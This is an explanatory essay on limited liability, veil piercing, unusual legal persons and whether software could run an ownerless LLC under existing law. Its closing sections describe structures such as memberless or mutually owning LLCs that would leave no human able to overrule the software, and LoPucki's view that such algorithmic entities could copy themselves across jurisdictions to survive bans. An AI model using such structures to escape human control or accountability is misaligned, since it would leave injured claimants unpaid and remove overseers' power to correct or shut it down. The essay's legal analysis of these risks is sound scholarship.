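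For now, someone who forms a Delaware LLC does not have to name its owners to the state or the federal government. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule as well. So an investigator may find the owner through the company's bank. A company that held only cryptocurrency might leave no such record.

### When courts pierce the veil

State law governs veil piercing in the US, and the tests differ more in wording than in substance. A claimant generally has to show that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would produce fraud or injustice. On the first point, judges consider whether the owner mixed her money with the company's, drained its funds, ignored formalities such as keeping records, or gave it too little capital. On the second, they give heavy weight to whether the owner misled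 creditors about who would pay. Judges weigh these factors together, so the result is hard to predict.

States also disagree about how much it matters that a company had too little capital. In *Minton v. Cavaney*, a 1961 case that Keating quoted, a girl drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. California's Supreme Court said owners could be personally liable if they gave a company too little capital and actively took part in running it. Carlton might well have lost under that rule.

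If Nora paid her household bills from Quayside's account, Tom would have a reasonable chance of reaching her savings. If she kept separate accounts and careful minutes, his chance would be much smaller, even if his injuries and Quayside's assets were the same. Most of the factors concern how the owner treated the company, and only the amount of capital bears directly on whether it could pay for the harm it was likely to do. Software could keep the accounts separate and the records complete at almost no cost, so a claimant against an AI-run company would have fewer of the usual arguments.

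English courts pierce the veil much more rarely. The leading modern case, *Prest v Petrodel Resources*, began as a divorce. A judge awarded Yasmin Prest £17.5 million from her husband Michael, an oil trader, and ordered that seven London properties be transferred to her towards that sum. The properties belonged to companies he controlled, which objected that they were not parties to the marriage.

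In the UK Supreme Court in 2013, Lord Sumption distinguished evasion from concealment. Evasion occurs when a person is already under a legal obligation or restriction and deliberately uses a company he controls to prevent its enforcement. A court may then pierce the corporate veil. In a 1962 case, for instance, a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he had acquired for the purpose. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. Concealment occurs when somebody uses a company to hide who really owns something or who really acted. A court can then establish the facts without piercing the veil.

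Michael Prest had put the houses in companies long before the marriage broke down, so he was not evading any obligation to his wife, Yasmin, and the court did not pierce the veil. But he had paid for the houses, and the judges inferred that the companies held them on trust for him. The houses therefore counted as his property, and Yasmin got them. Some of the other judges doubted that every case would fit Sumption's two categories.

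The evasion principle would not help Tom, because Nora formed Quayside before she owed him anything. The Court of Appeal had already accepted in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), a case about asbestos injuries, that a corporate group may arrange its affairs so that future liabilities fall on one member rather than another. Carlton would probably have been safer from liability in Britain.

### How often claimants succeed

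In *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), Robert Thompson reviewed about 1,600 American decisions issued up to 1985. Courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. To his surprise, claimants succeeded more often in contract cases (about 42%) than in tort cases (about 31%), which involve injuries and other civil wrongs. One would expect the reverse, since tort victims, unlike people who make contracts, cannot protect themselves in advance.

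Peter Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, examined 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006 and found that just under 49% of claims succeeded. When he counted fraud as a separate category, tort claims did slightly better than contract claims, so Thompson's surprising result may be partly due to how he sorted the cases. Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, used software to analyse the text of more than 9,000 decisions. They argued that most successful claims serve one of three purposes: making a regulatory statute effective, preventing owners from misleading creditors, or protecting the fair division of assets in bankruptcy. They gave undercapitalisation much less weight than judges' lists of factors would suggest.

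Tom can't work out his chances from these figures, because the studies count only cases that reached a written decision, which are a biased sample of all unpaid claims against companies. A lawyer is unlikely to take on a case against an owner who kept tidy accounts, and an owner who plainly looted the company will often settle, so the cases that courts decide tend to be close. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) showed that this sorting can push success rates towards half whatever the legal standard is. A state could make piercing much harder and see little change in its success rate, because claimants would stop bringing the weaker cases.

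Counting individual decisions can also mislead. The 1966 decision in *Walkovszky* would count as a loss for the claimant, but he revived his claim two years later.

### Other ways to reach the people behind a company

A claimant often does better to show that an owner or director was negligent herself, as Nora might have been in setting the robot's speed. The same approach can reach a parent company. David Chandler developed asbestosis decades after working for a subsidiary of Cape, a British asbestos manufacturer, and by the time he found out, the subsidiary no longer existed. In 2012 the Court of Appeal made Cape pay because Cape knew more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos, had known that the factory was unsafe, and had been involved in the group's health and safety policy. This approach may not help a claimant if nobody behind the company was careless. It also gives a parent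 some reason to stay out of its subsidiaries' safety decisions, when the public might need it to be involved.

Directors owe duties too, but mostly to the company itself, and a liquidator usually enforces them once the company has failed. The UK Supreme Court considered how far these duties protect creditors in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). AWA had agreed to share the cost of cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin. In 2009, while it was solvent, its directors paid a dividend of €135 million to its parent, Sequana. AWA failed almost ten years later. The court decided that directors must consider creditors' interests once a company is insolvent or close to it, or once an insolvent liquidation is probable. A real risk of insolvency at some later date was not enough, so the claim against the directors failed.

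Sequana lost its advantage in separate proceedings, where the English courts found that one purpose of the dividend was to put money beyond the reach of those who might claim for the river. A statute lets courts undo such transactions, and it can protect people who have no claim yet. In New York, Fuld similarly said that if Walkovszky won against the cab company and could not collect, he could sue Carlton for any dividends the company had wrongfully paid out. These remedies recover only money that was once in the company, so they would not help Tom if Nora had never put enough into Quayside.

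Criminal law can punish people who escape civil liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a supermarket chain's Baltimore food warehouse. The chain's president had told his staff to deal with the problem, but the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended to break the law. His fine was only $250, and this rule applies to a limited range of offences, mainly involving food, drugs and public health. But the rule gives senior managers a reason to check that their subordinates, or their software, have followed instructions. Prosecution does not in itself compensate victims, and it requires a person who was responsible.

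### Should limited liability bind people who never agreed to it?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the best-known economic defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They argue that limited liability spares investors the trouble of watching one another and lets them spread their savings over many companies. With unlimited liability, each additional shareholding could cost them everything they own, so cautious people would invest in few companies. Limited liability also makes shares easier to trade, which keeps managers in check because an outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Managers can also take on risky projects that are worthwhile on average, because investors with shares in many companies can bear an occasional failure.

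Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledged that limited liability gives owners an incentive to take risks at the expense of involuntary creditors, such as people the company injures. They thought insurance would reduce the problem, because managers and others with a lot to lose from a bankruptcy would want the company to buy it. They also noted that limited liability has smaller benefits in companies with few shareholders, who usually manage the business themselves. They thought this helped explain why courts pierce the veil of small companies but not public ones.

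*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, 1991) argues that limited liability should not apply to involuntary creditors, such as accident victims, even in public companies. It proposes that each shareholder pay unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. Someone with 1% of Quayside would owe Tom $3,800 of his missing $380,000, however rich or poor the other shareholders were. She would not need to investigate them, so the shares would remain easy to trade. Ordinary lenders could still collect only from the company. This answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's case, because most of the benefits they described do not depend on making accident victims bear losses.

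Some evidence suggests that companies do take more risks at others' expense when they are shielded from liability. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) examines a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% compared with others, seemingly because they invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more. The study covers large industrial groups, so the effect may differ in size for a small delivery company, but Nora would have the same incentive.

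Critics of Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that creditors could collect from shareholders. Janet Cooper Alexander (1992) pointed out that a state court may have no jurisdiction over thousands of shareholders who live elsewhere. Joseph Grundfest (1992) predicted that risky companies' shares would end up with investors whom creditors could not reach, such as foreign funds. California offers a partial test because it made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931. Mark Weinstein (2003) studied share prices around the time this rule ended and found little sign that investors valued their new protection from liability. That suggests the old rule had not been ruinous for business, though it might also mean that creditors had seldom managed to enforce it.

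These objections are much weaker for a company with one owner who lives nearby. Tom would need to sue only Nora, and holding her liable would have no noticeable effect on the capital markets. But he would need to know that she was the owner.

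## What happens when a new kind of legal person is created without clear rules on who answers for it?

Tom may struggle to reach Nora's money, but company law has rules about when he can. Governments and courts have also created legal persons that are not ordinary companies, some without such rules. The table shows who acts for several of these legal persons, who can sue them, what they own, and who is responsible for their debts if they cannot pay.

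| Legal person | Who acts for it | Who can sue it | What it owns | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Tin Council, a treaty body that collapsed in 1985 | Officials who answered to its member states | Anyone with an arbitration award against it, or for whom it had waived its immunity | Tin, much of it pledged to lenders | Nobody whom an English court would order to pay |
| United Nations | The Secretary-General and staff | Nobody, unless it waives its immunity | Funds of billions of dollars a year | Member states, which pay into its budget but owe claimants nothing directly |
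| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Two appointed guardians | In principle, anyone with a claim | Parts of the riverbed | The guardians, but only in the river's name |
| Nature in Ecuador | Anyone who chooses to sue for it | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hindu idol | A manager | People with claims on its property | Land and money that worshippers have given | Nobody |
| Ganges and Yamuna, under a 2017 Indian ruling | Named officials | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly the state |
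| Ship | Its owner and captain | Anyone with a maritime claim | Nothing, but a court can sell the ship itself | The owner, usually with an insurer |

### The International Tin Council

In 1954, a group of tin-producing and tin-buying countries agreed to steady the metal's volatile price. They set up the International Tin Council in London, which bought tin for a stockpile when the price fell to an agreed floor and sold it when the price reached a ceiling. The Council could also limit producing members' exports. The sixth version of the agreement took effect in 1982, with 23 states and the European Economic Community as members.

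The treaty gave the Council "legal personality". The UK implemented this through a 1972 order, which granted the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate" and some immunity from English courts. Neither document stated who would pay if the Council's trading debts exceeded the value of its tin. The second agreement, in 1960, had clauses protecting member countries from liability for the Council's borrowing, but the sixth omitted these clauses. Its drafters seem to have assumed that selling the stockpile would always cover the debts.

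Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, traces the collapse to a disagreement among the members. Some wanted to steady the price, and others wanted to keep it high to help poorer producing countries. The producing members cut their exports by almost 40%, but Brazil, which was not a member, and smugglers in south-east Asia sold more. The Council bought over 50,000 tonnes in 1982 alone to hold the price up.

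Exchange rates made this more expensive. The Council had set its floor in Malaysian ringgits, which moved with the US dollar, but it borrowed mainly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor went from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. Malaysia alone had enough votes to block a lower floor. Then the pound recovered, which reduced the sterling value of the tin that the Council's banks held as security. The banks asked for more security.

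In May 1985 the chairman of the International Tin Council warned its members that the market might collapse and leave debts they would have to meet. On 24 October the manager of the tin stockpile phoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had run out of money. The Council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million, about a third owed to banks and other financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. Tin fell below £4,000 a tonne, less than the average cost of mining it anywhere but Brazil. Bolivia, which had left the scheme, laid off more than 20,000 miners.

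A trade minister told Parliament in March 1986 that Britain was willing to pay its share of the debts and was calling on the other members to do the same (Hansard, 1986). Several other European governments regarded the Council as an independent business that they had no duty to save. The creditors proposed to move the Council's tin and debts into a new company that would sell the tin gradually. Most members supported this plan conditionally, but Indonesia and Thailand vetoed it.

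### Why the member states did not have to pay

The creditors could take action against the Council, because its immunity did not cover arbitration awards or cases in which it had agreed to be sued. One broker, J. H. Rayner, won an award of about £16 million, but the Council did not pay it. The creditors therefore sued the member states. In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously rejected all their arguments.

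The creditors argued that the Council was only a name under which the states traded together, because the 1972 order gave it a company's capacities without incorporating it. The judges answered that Parliament had no reason to grant the capacity to own land and make contracts unless there was a person to exercise it. The Council was therefore separate from its members, and it alone had made the contracts.

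The creditors still argued that it might be the kind of legal person whose members are liable alongside it, like the partners in a Scottish partnership. Lord Oliver agreed that Parliament could create such a person. Parliament had done so in 1844, when it let companies register but expressly kept their shareholders liable. The 1972 order contained no such express words. So when the law creates a separate person without mentioning its members' liability, an English court will presume that they have none.

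The creditors argued that, under international law, states that set up a trading organisation must cover its debts unless the treaty clearly excludes this. Lord Oliver initially found this argument attractive, and one of the three judges in the Court of Appeal had agreed with it. The Lords found no good evidence that states had ever accepted such a rule. They also held that English courts could not enforce the tin agreement because Parliament had not made it part of domestic law. Lord Oliver accepted that the creditors would have lost even if the treaty had expressly promised that the states would pay.

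The creditors also claimed that the Council had acted as the states' agent. The claim failed for the same reason as in *Salomon*, where the Lords refused to treat a company as its owner's agent merely because he controlled it. The Exchange's standard contract also counted against the brokers, because it described both sides as principals.

Critics of legal personhood for AI often cite the case, and some accounts of it are misleading. The Council's official aim was to keep the price of tin within a range, though by the 1980s it was mostly propping the price up. These accounts instead describe the states as trying to corner the market. At least one bank successfully sued the Council, and several brokers won awards, although the same accounts say it was impossible to sue. They also say that an unfamiliar kind of entity defeated the judges, but Lord Templeman thought the case raised "a short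 question" about the wording of the 1972 order, and he followed *Salomon*.

Separate personality, the same rule that protects Nora, protected the states. Their own immunity did not decide the case. The Court of Appeal had held that they had no immunity because the dispute was commercial, and the House of Lords did not need to rule on that question.

Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He pointed out that in 1944 a minister had assured Parliament that international organisations would not leave British contractors without redress. He thought the states that had paid for the stockpile should cover its debts in the same proportions, but that only diplomacy could achieve this.

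The states settled two months later without admitting liability, after the creditors had waited over four years for payment. They agreed to pay £182.5 million on 30 March 1990, of which Britain would contribute up to £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990). Mallory estimates that the payment covered about 40% of the claims, but his total of £513 million makes it about 36%. The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance* similarly reports that the 36 creditors accepted slightly more than a third of what they had demanded.

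Mallory has limited sympathy for the creditors. The banks had demanded tin worth 125% of their loans as security, which they would probably not have done if they believed they were lending to governments. Most of the banks that sued had also left out the arbitration clause that the Council was obliged to accept. Like the bank that lent to Quayside, they could have asked for a guarantee, which a pedestrian run over by one of the Council's vans could not have done.

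### A tribunal that looked behind the legal person

In the 1790s New York State promised the Cayuga Nation, one of the Iroquois peoples, $1,800 a year. Quimbee's *The Cayuga Indians Case* explains that the Cayugas divided during the War of 1812. Those in Canada sided with Britain and those in the United States with the Americans. New York then paid only the American group. A century later Britain brought a claim before an international tribunal on behalf of the Canadian Cayugas, who could not bring one themselves.

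New York law treated the Cayuga Nation as a single legal entity, and the state kept paying it. International law did not recognise the tribe as a legal person. In the British-American Claims Arbitral Tribunal's *Cayuga Indians Claim Case* (1926), the arbitrators looked behind the entity to the people New York's promised payments were meant to benefit, and awarded $100,000 for the Canadian Cayugas.

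The arbitrators could do this because the two governments had agreed in advance that they should apply equity, meaning general principles of fairness, as well as international law. The judges in the tin case had no such instruction. A legislature that creates a new kind of legal person could give courts a similar power to look past it to the people behind it. But the Cayuga award is only a partial precedent for making owners pay, because the arbitrators were deciding who should receive money. Judges are likely to be more cautious about imposing a debt on someone who never agreed to it.

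### The United Nations

In September 1948, members of an extremist Zionist group murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation from the government responsible, but its Charter had no provision on whether it could bring such a claim. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which advised in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) that the UN could. The Court reasoned that the member states had given the UN tasks it could not carry out unless it was an international person. It added that the UN was not a state and that its rights and duties depended on its purposes. Israel, which was not yet a UN member at the time of the murder, later paid compensation.

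The Court had decided that the UN could bring claims against others, but a 1946 convention mostly determined whether anyone could bring a claim against the UN. The convention gives the UN immunity from every kind of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. In return, the UN must provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes, such as claims for injury, but the convention does not create a court that can make it do so.

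Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, killing about 10,000 people and sickening more than 800,000. UN peacekeepers from Nepal had almost certainly brought the disease, and sewage from their camp had reached a tributary of the country's largest river. In 2011 some 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation and a public apology. In 2013 the UN refused to consider their claims, saying that they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

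Victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to offer them a way to settle the dispute. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the convention did not make immunity conditional on the UN keeping its promise to provide a settlement procedure. Later that year Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people and proposed a $400 million programme to fight cholera and help its victims. The programme relied on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

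The tin creditors could enforce their rights against the Council, but it had too little money to pay them. The UN had plenty of money, but no court would order it to pay the Haitians. There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because without it any country hosting a UN mission could use its courts to obstruct the mission. But the UN could have kept its immunity from national courts and still let an independent panel decide the Haitians' claims. Its rules provide for claims commissions in peacekeeping disputes, though it has never set one up.

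### Rivers, ecosystems and idols

A river cannot sign a contract or instruct a lawyer, so a law that makes it a person has to appoint somebody to act for it. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 did this for the Whanganui River as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the region, who had pursued claims over the river for well over a century. The river has two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. They exercise its rights, carry out its duties and take responsibility for its liabilities.

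The Act also transferred the government's parts of the riverbed to the river and set up a NZ$30 million fund for its health. It did not give the river ownership of the water, and it preserved existing private property rights. Parliament therefore answered most of the questions in the table before anyone had to sue. It is less clear what would happen if the river owed someone a large sum, since selling the riverbed would defeat the purpose of the Act.

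Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to respect for its existence and allows any person or community to demand that the authorities uphold it. In 2011 two residents sued the provincial government of Loja because builders widening a road had dumped rock and soil into the Vilcabamba River. They won, and the court ordered the government to repair the damage. The plaintiffs did not have to own land on the river or show that the dumping had harmed them personally.

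Letting anyone sue on nature's behalf reduces the risk that an official guardian will do nothing, perhaps because the government that appointed her is the polluter. But it also means that nobody has a duty to act, and two people may go to court with opposite ideas of what the river needs. Nature in Ecuador has rights but no liabilities, so a farmer whose field floods cannot sue it. This is acceptable because he could not have sued a river before the constitution changed either.

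Hindu idols are a much older example. An idol can own the land and money that worshippers dedicate to it, and a manager called a *shebait* looks after this property. Indian courts compare the manager's powers to those of a guardian running a child's estate. The manager can borrow against the property or sell it only if the idol needs the money or would benefit. A lender who doesn't make reasonable enquiries about that need or benefit may be unable to recover the loan from the idol's property.

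The manager's interests may conflict with the idol's. The 1925 Privy Council case arose from a family quarrel over whether one of the managers could move the idol to his own house during his turn to conduct the worship. The judges thought the idol's interests needed separate representation, and sent the case back so that a court could appoint an independent person to speak for it. A company's liquidator can play a similar role, but usually only after the company has failed.

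In the 2019 dispute over a religious site at Ayodhya, India's Supreme Court accepted that the deity Ram was a legal person but rejected the argument that the land itself was one. The judges reasoned that if the land were a person, nobody else could own it, and rival claims would disappear without a hearing. Creating a legal person can thus take rights away from people who are not involved in creating it.

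In March 2017, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries to be legal persons with rights, duties and liabilities, relying partly on the law of idols. It named three officials to act as their parents, including the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant. The judges hoped to protect the rivers from pollution, but they did not explain what liabilities a river might have or who would pay for them.

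The state government appealed. It asked whether families who lost relatives in a flood could now sue the chief secretary for damages, and whether the state would have to pay. It also pointed out that the rivers flow through several other states, where its officials have no authority. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017. No flood victim had yet brought such a claim, and a court might well have rejected it. But the Uttarakhand judges had created several legal persons in a single ruling and left to later cases the matters that New Zealand's Parliament had spent years negotiating for one river, namely who would act for it and what it would own.

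### Seizing a ship without finding its owner

Maritime law gives a claimant a way to collect even if he does not know who owns the ship. Suppose a cargo ship damages a pier in an English port, and its registered owner is a shell company with hidden shareholders. The pier's owner can ask the Admiralty Court to arrest the ship, meaning a court officer detains it in port. The shipowner's insurer will usually offer a guarantee within days, because an idle ship loses money. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

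Some claims, including those for collision damage and crew wages, create a maritime lien, a right over the ship that survives its sale. These claims generally also rank ahead of the ship's mortgage. Walkovszky had no such right over the taxi that hit him, so the lender's claim to it ranked ahead of his.

None of this requires the ship to be a full legal person, and it cannot own property or sue anyone. American courts have traditionally treated the ship itself as the wrongdoer, but in 1997 Britain's highest court decided in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* that the real defendant is the owner. Even so, claimants can arrest ships in both countries.

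Arrest has limits too. The ship may have sunk, may be worth less than the claim, or may stay away from ports where a court would detain it. Many shipowners also put each vessel in a separate company, much as Carlton did with his cabs. Most maritime countries let a claimant arrest another ship with the same owner, but this does not help if each company owns only one. South Africa also allows the arrest of a ship owned by a different company under the same control.

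If similar rules applied on land, Tom could get a court to seize the robot that knocked him down, and he would be paid from its sale before the bank. But the robot might sell for $5,000, and the court has awarded him $400,000. Seizing the software that steered it would probably help him even less, because Nora could run another copy.

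## Can an AI system already run its own company under existing law?

Nora could also try to leave Quayside entirely and let the software run it. Tom would then be suing a company that no person owns or runs. Some lawyers think American law already allows such a company, though people often confuse it with two more ordinary arrangements.

### Advising, managing and doing without owners

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm to its board (Turner, *Robot Rules*, 2019). Software cannot legally be a director, so the firm's human directors remained responsible for its decisions.

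Software can also manage a company that people own. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that American law requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets other legal persons manage firms such as LLCs. A program is not a legal person, so Nora could not formally appoint it as Quayside's manager. But she could adopt a rule that Quayside does whatever the program decides. She would still own the company and could change the rule, sell the robots or close the business. If she handed over control carelessly, Tom could sue her for negligence.

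In an ownerless company, no human would have those powers. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) recounts an example that the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986. His fictional Personless Corporation bought back all its own shares, dismissed its employees and handed its management to computers, but kept making small widgets. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status had hardly changed, since it could still enforce its contracts and had to perform them.

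### An LLC without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a real LLC could end up in the same position. He gave the example of software that runs a network of vending machines and pays people in bitcoin to install and restock them. Bitcoin mattered to his argument because software can hold and spend it without a bank account.

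The founder first forms an LLC with herself as the only member, which is routine. She then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, under which the company will act as a particular program decides. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that such an agreement can be specific enough to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer contracts and the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. Next she transfers the software and any hardware to the LLC. Finally she withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

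Most of the legal doubt concerns the founder's withdrawal from the LLC. In Delaware a member can generally resign only as the operating agreement allows, so the founder would have to include a right to resign in that agreement. State laws also dissolve LLCs that have no members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) relies on two of these laws. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. In New York it dissolves unless the last member's representative agrees, within 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement sets, to continue the LLC and supply a new member.

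Bayern argues that founders can contract out of both deadlines. The model law strongly supports him, because the 90-day rule is not on its list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. The official commentary also describes the 90-day rule as a default, meaning that it applies only if the agreement does not replace it. New York's wording supports him less. It lets the founder give her representative longer to find a new member, but it still seems to assume that there will be one. A founder who set the period at a thousand years would risk a judge calling it an evasion.

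Even if Bayern is wrong about the deadlines and the LLC is dissolved when they expire, it continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs. This can take years, and the LLC can sue and be sued during that time. Bayern thinks software could control this stage too.

### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic, the lawyer Matthew Scherer, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a company without members stops being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York itself provides for a period without members. Virginia and the model law let an LLC begin without any, so that lawyers can keep ready-made companies for future clients. These examples show that an LLC can lawfully lack members for a time, but not that it can do so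 forever, since a ready-made company is meant to gain members eventually.

Scherer also thinks that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies that the question would probably reach a judge only after the company had done a lot of business. Suppose a robot's LLC bought a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discovered eight months later, when the house was worth $390,000, that no human was behind the buyer. Bayern asks who would have been wronged, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. But a court could let the purchase stand and order the LLC to sell the house, pay its debts and close.

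No court seems to have decided the point. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki also doubts that the statutes allow a permanently memberless LLC, although he fears such companies far more than Bayern does.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a workaround that his critics find harder to dismiss. Suppose Nora forms two LLCs, Quayside and Harbourside, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the same software. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, the other company, which LLC statutes allow.

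Delaware corporate law bars corporations from voting shares held in this circular way. LLC statutes generally have no such rule, and Bayern's two companies would not need to vote, since their agreements already require them to follow the software. LoPucki accepts that the arrangement probably works in all or nearly all states. Scherer wrote in a 2017 blog post on New York law that he saw nothing that would obviously prevent it.

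This would leave Tom in a poor position. He could sue Quayside, which would still need a registered agent and, in Delaware, a human contact. The software could hire that person. But if Tom persuaded a court to pierce the veil, he would reach only Harbourside, whose sole asset might be its stake in Quayside. LLC statutes often let a member ask a court to dissolve a company that has stopped working properly, but here the only member would be another company controlled by the same software. Tom's best claim might be that Nora was negligent in setting up the arrangement, but he would have to find her, and she might already have spent the profits.

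Founders could get close to the same result with human members who have no real power. Bayern imagines a founder paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder also paid 20 of them to promise always to vote no, nobody could overrule the software. This arrangement would satisfy a court that insisted on human members.

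### English, German and Swiss law

In 2017 Bayern and five co-authors looked for similar openings in English, German and Swiss law. They suggested structures that software might use and encouraged lawyers elsewhere to search their own countries' laws. Removing the people is harder in Europe, however, because UK companies and GmbHs need human directors. A figurehead could fill the post but would risk punishment.

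German owners also risk liability. LoPucki cites a rule that makes GmbH shareholders liable to the company if they deliberately or through gross negligence let a person who may not be a director manage it, and that person then breaches duties owed to the company. A court would have to decide whether software counts as a "person" under this rule. A Swiss foundation has no owners, but it needs a board, and a public authority usually supervises it.

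Bayern's argument requires only one jurisdiction that allows memberless LLCs. American states generally recognise a company formed in another state and apply that state's law to its internal management. If Virginia accepted memberless LLCs, a California court would probably treat one formed there as a valid company.

### Why LoPucki thinks such companies would be hard to stop

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, calls a company that software controls without human participation an algorithmic entity. He thinks Bayern was too cautious in assuming that corporations were unsuitable for this because their directors must be human. Delaware's corporate statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute itself or the company's certificate. To test this exception, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided that it would have no board and that an LLC would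 manage it. The state accepted the filing, but officials at the register mostly check paperwork, so this is better evidence that somebody can create such a corporation than that a court would uphold it.

His larger argument is that governments compete for company registrations. A company can register in one place and do business in another while staying under the company law of the first. Registration fees, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, give governments a reason to offer the laws founders want. If one state banned algorithmic entities, founders could register in another, and existing entities could move or make copies of themselves. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of adopting a ban. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average.

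He expects criminals to find these companies especially useful. Software can already collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it cannot lease a warehouse, open a bank account or sue a supplier in its own name. It could pretend to be human, but somebody might eventually ask to meet in person. A company would give it a lawful identity and could send a different employee to each meeting without arousing suspicion. The founder might also escape punishment. If she told the software only to maximise profit and it committed fraud, prosecutors might be able to prove that she was reckless in launching it but not that she intended the fraud.

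Bayern argued that ownerless companies add little to these dangers, because software can already do the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that the collaborator matters because the police can arrest her, her friends can talk her out of it, and she would refuse to do some things. Software might have no such limits, and the threat of prison cannot deter it.

LoPucki is right that a human collaborator is a weak point, but most criminals would have little reason to give up control just to avoid having one. Someone who wants the profits of a fraud has to take them out of the company, and investigators can trace that money. His argument applies better to founders who want to cause harm for its own sake, such as terrorists, or who want to distance themselves from whatever the software does.

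Events since 2018 partly support his claims about competition. He thought Congress was very unlikely to make companies report their owners, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act three years later, but the Treasury has now exempted every American company from it. Some states have also declared that AI cannot be a legal person, but such a law may not affect an LLC that follows software's decisions, because the LLC is the legal person.

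### Could a company make software easier to govern?

In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued that software that no human directs might soon enter the legal system through companies such as the zero-member LLC, and they saw this as an opportunity. They preferred it to a ban on powerful AI because a company gives courts and claimants a definite entity to hold responsible. They also proposed building knowledge of the law into AI systems and training other systems to check that they comply. In a companion article for general readers, they added that an AI running an LLC would have an incentive to obey the law. For example, businesses usually require their trading partners to carry liability insurance, so the AI would need to keep its company insured.

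This is nearly the opposite of LoPucki's view that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity. Which view is right depends on how the software works. A program that pursues long-term profit may avoid fines and keep its insurance because it needs the company to keep operating. A program with a single task to finish and no use for the company afterwards would have less reason to do so. Trading partners' demands would also not help Tom much if the company sold only to the public, because consumers do not ask for insurance certificates.

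Delaware officials have been more doubtful than the professors, at least about the first step. In mid-2025 the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI system probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved in forming one, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Software cannot sign the certificate, but in Bayern's method a human founder signs it and then leaves. The first company might then be able to sign for the next as its authorised person, since Delaware counts companies as persons. The commission was considering whether to let AI systems form companies themselves, and the state has since drafted a bill to create a separate kind of AI-managed company.

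### A pilot in Cyprus

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, proposes a pair of European limited companies that would let an AI system run a business while people keep control (*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, 2026). The AI system would make the day-to-day decisions of an operating company, which could own property and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and act as its director, with the power to veto decisions and shut the system down. Brensing favours Cyprus or Malta because they let one company be the director of another.

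The operating company would publish quarterly reports, keep tamper-resistant logs of important decisions and undergo a yearly audit. If it broke criminal law or suffered a serious security breach, the holding company would take over immediately. Half of the net profit would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. The other half would stay in the business.

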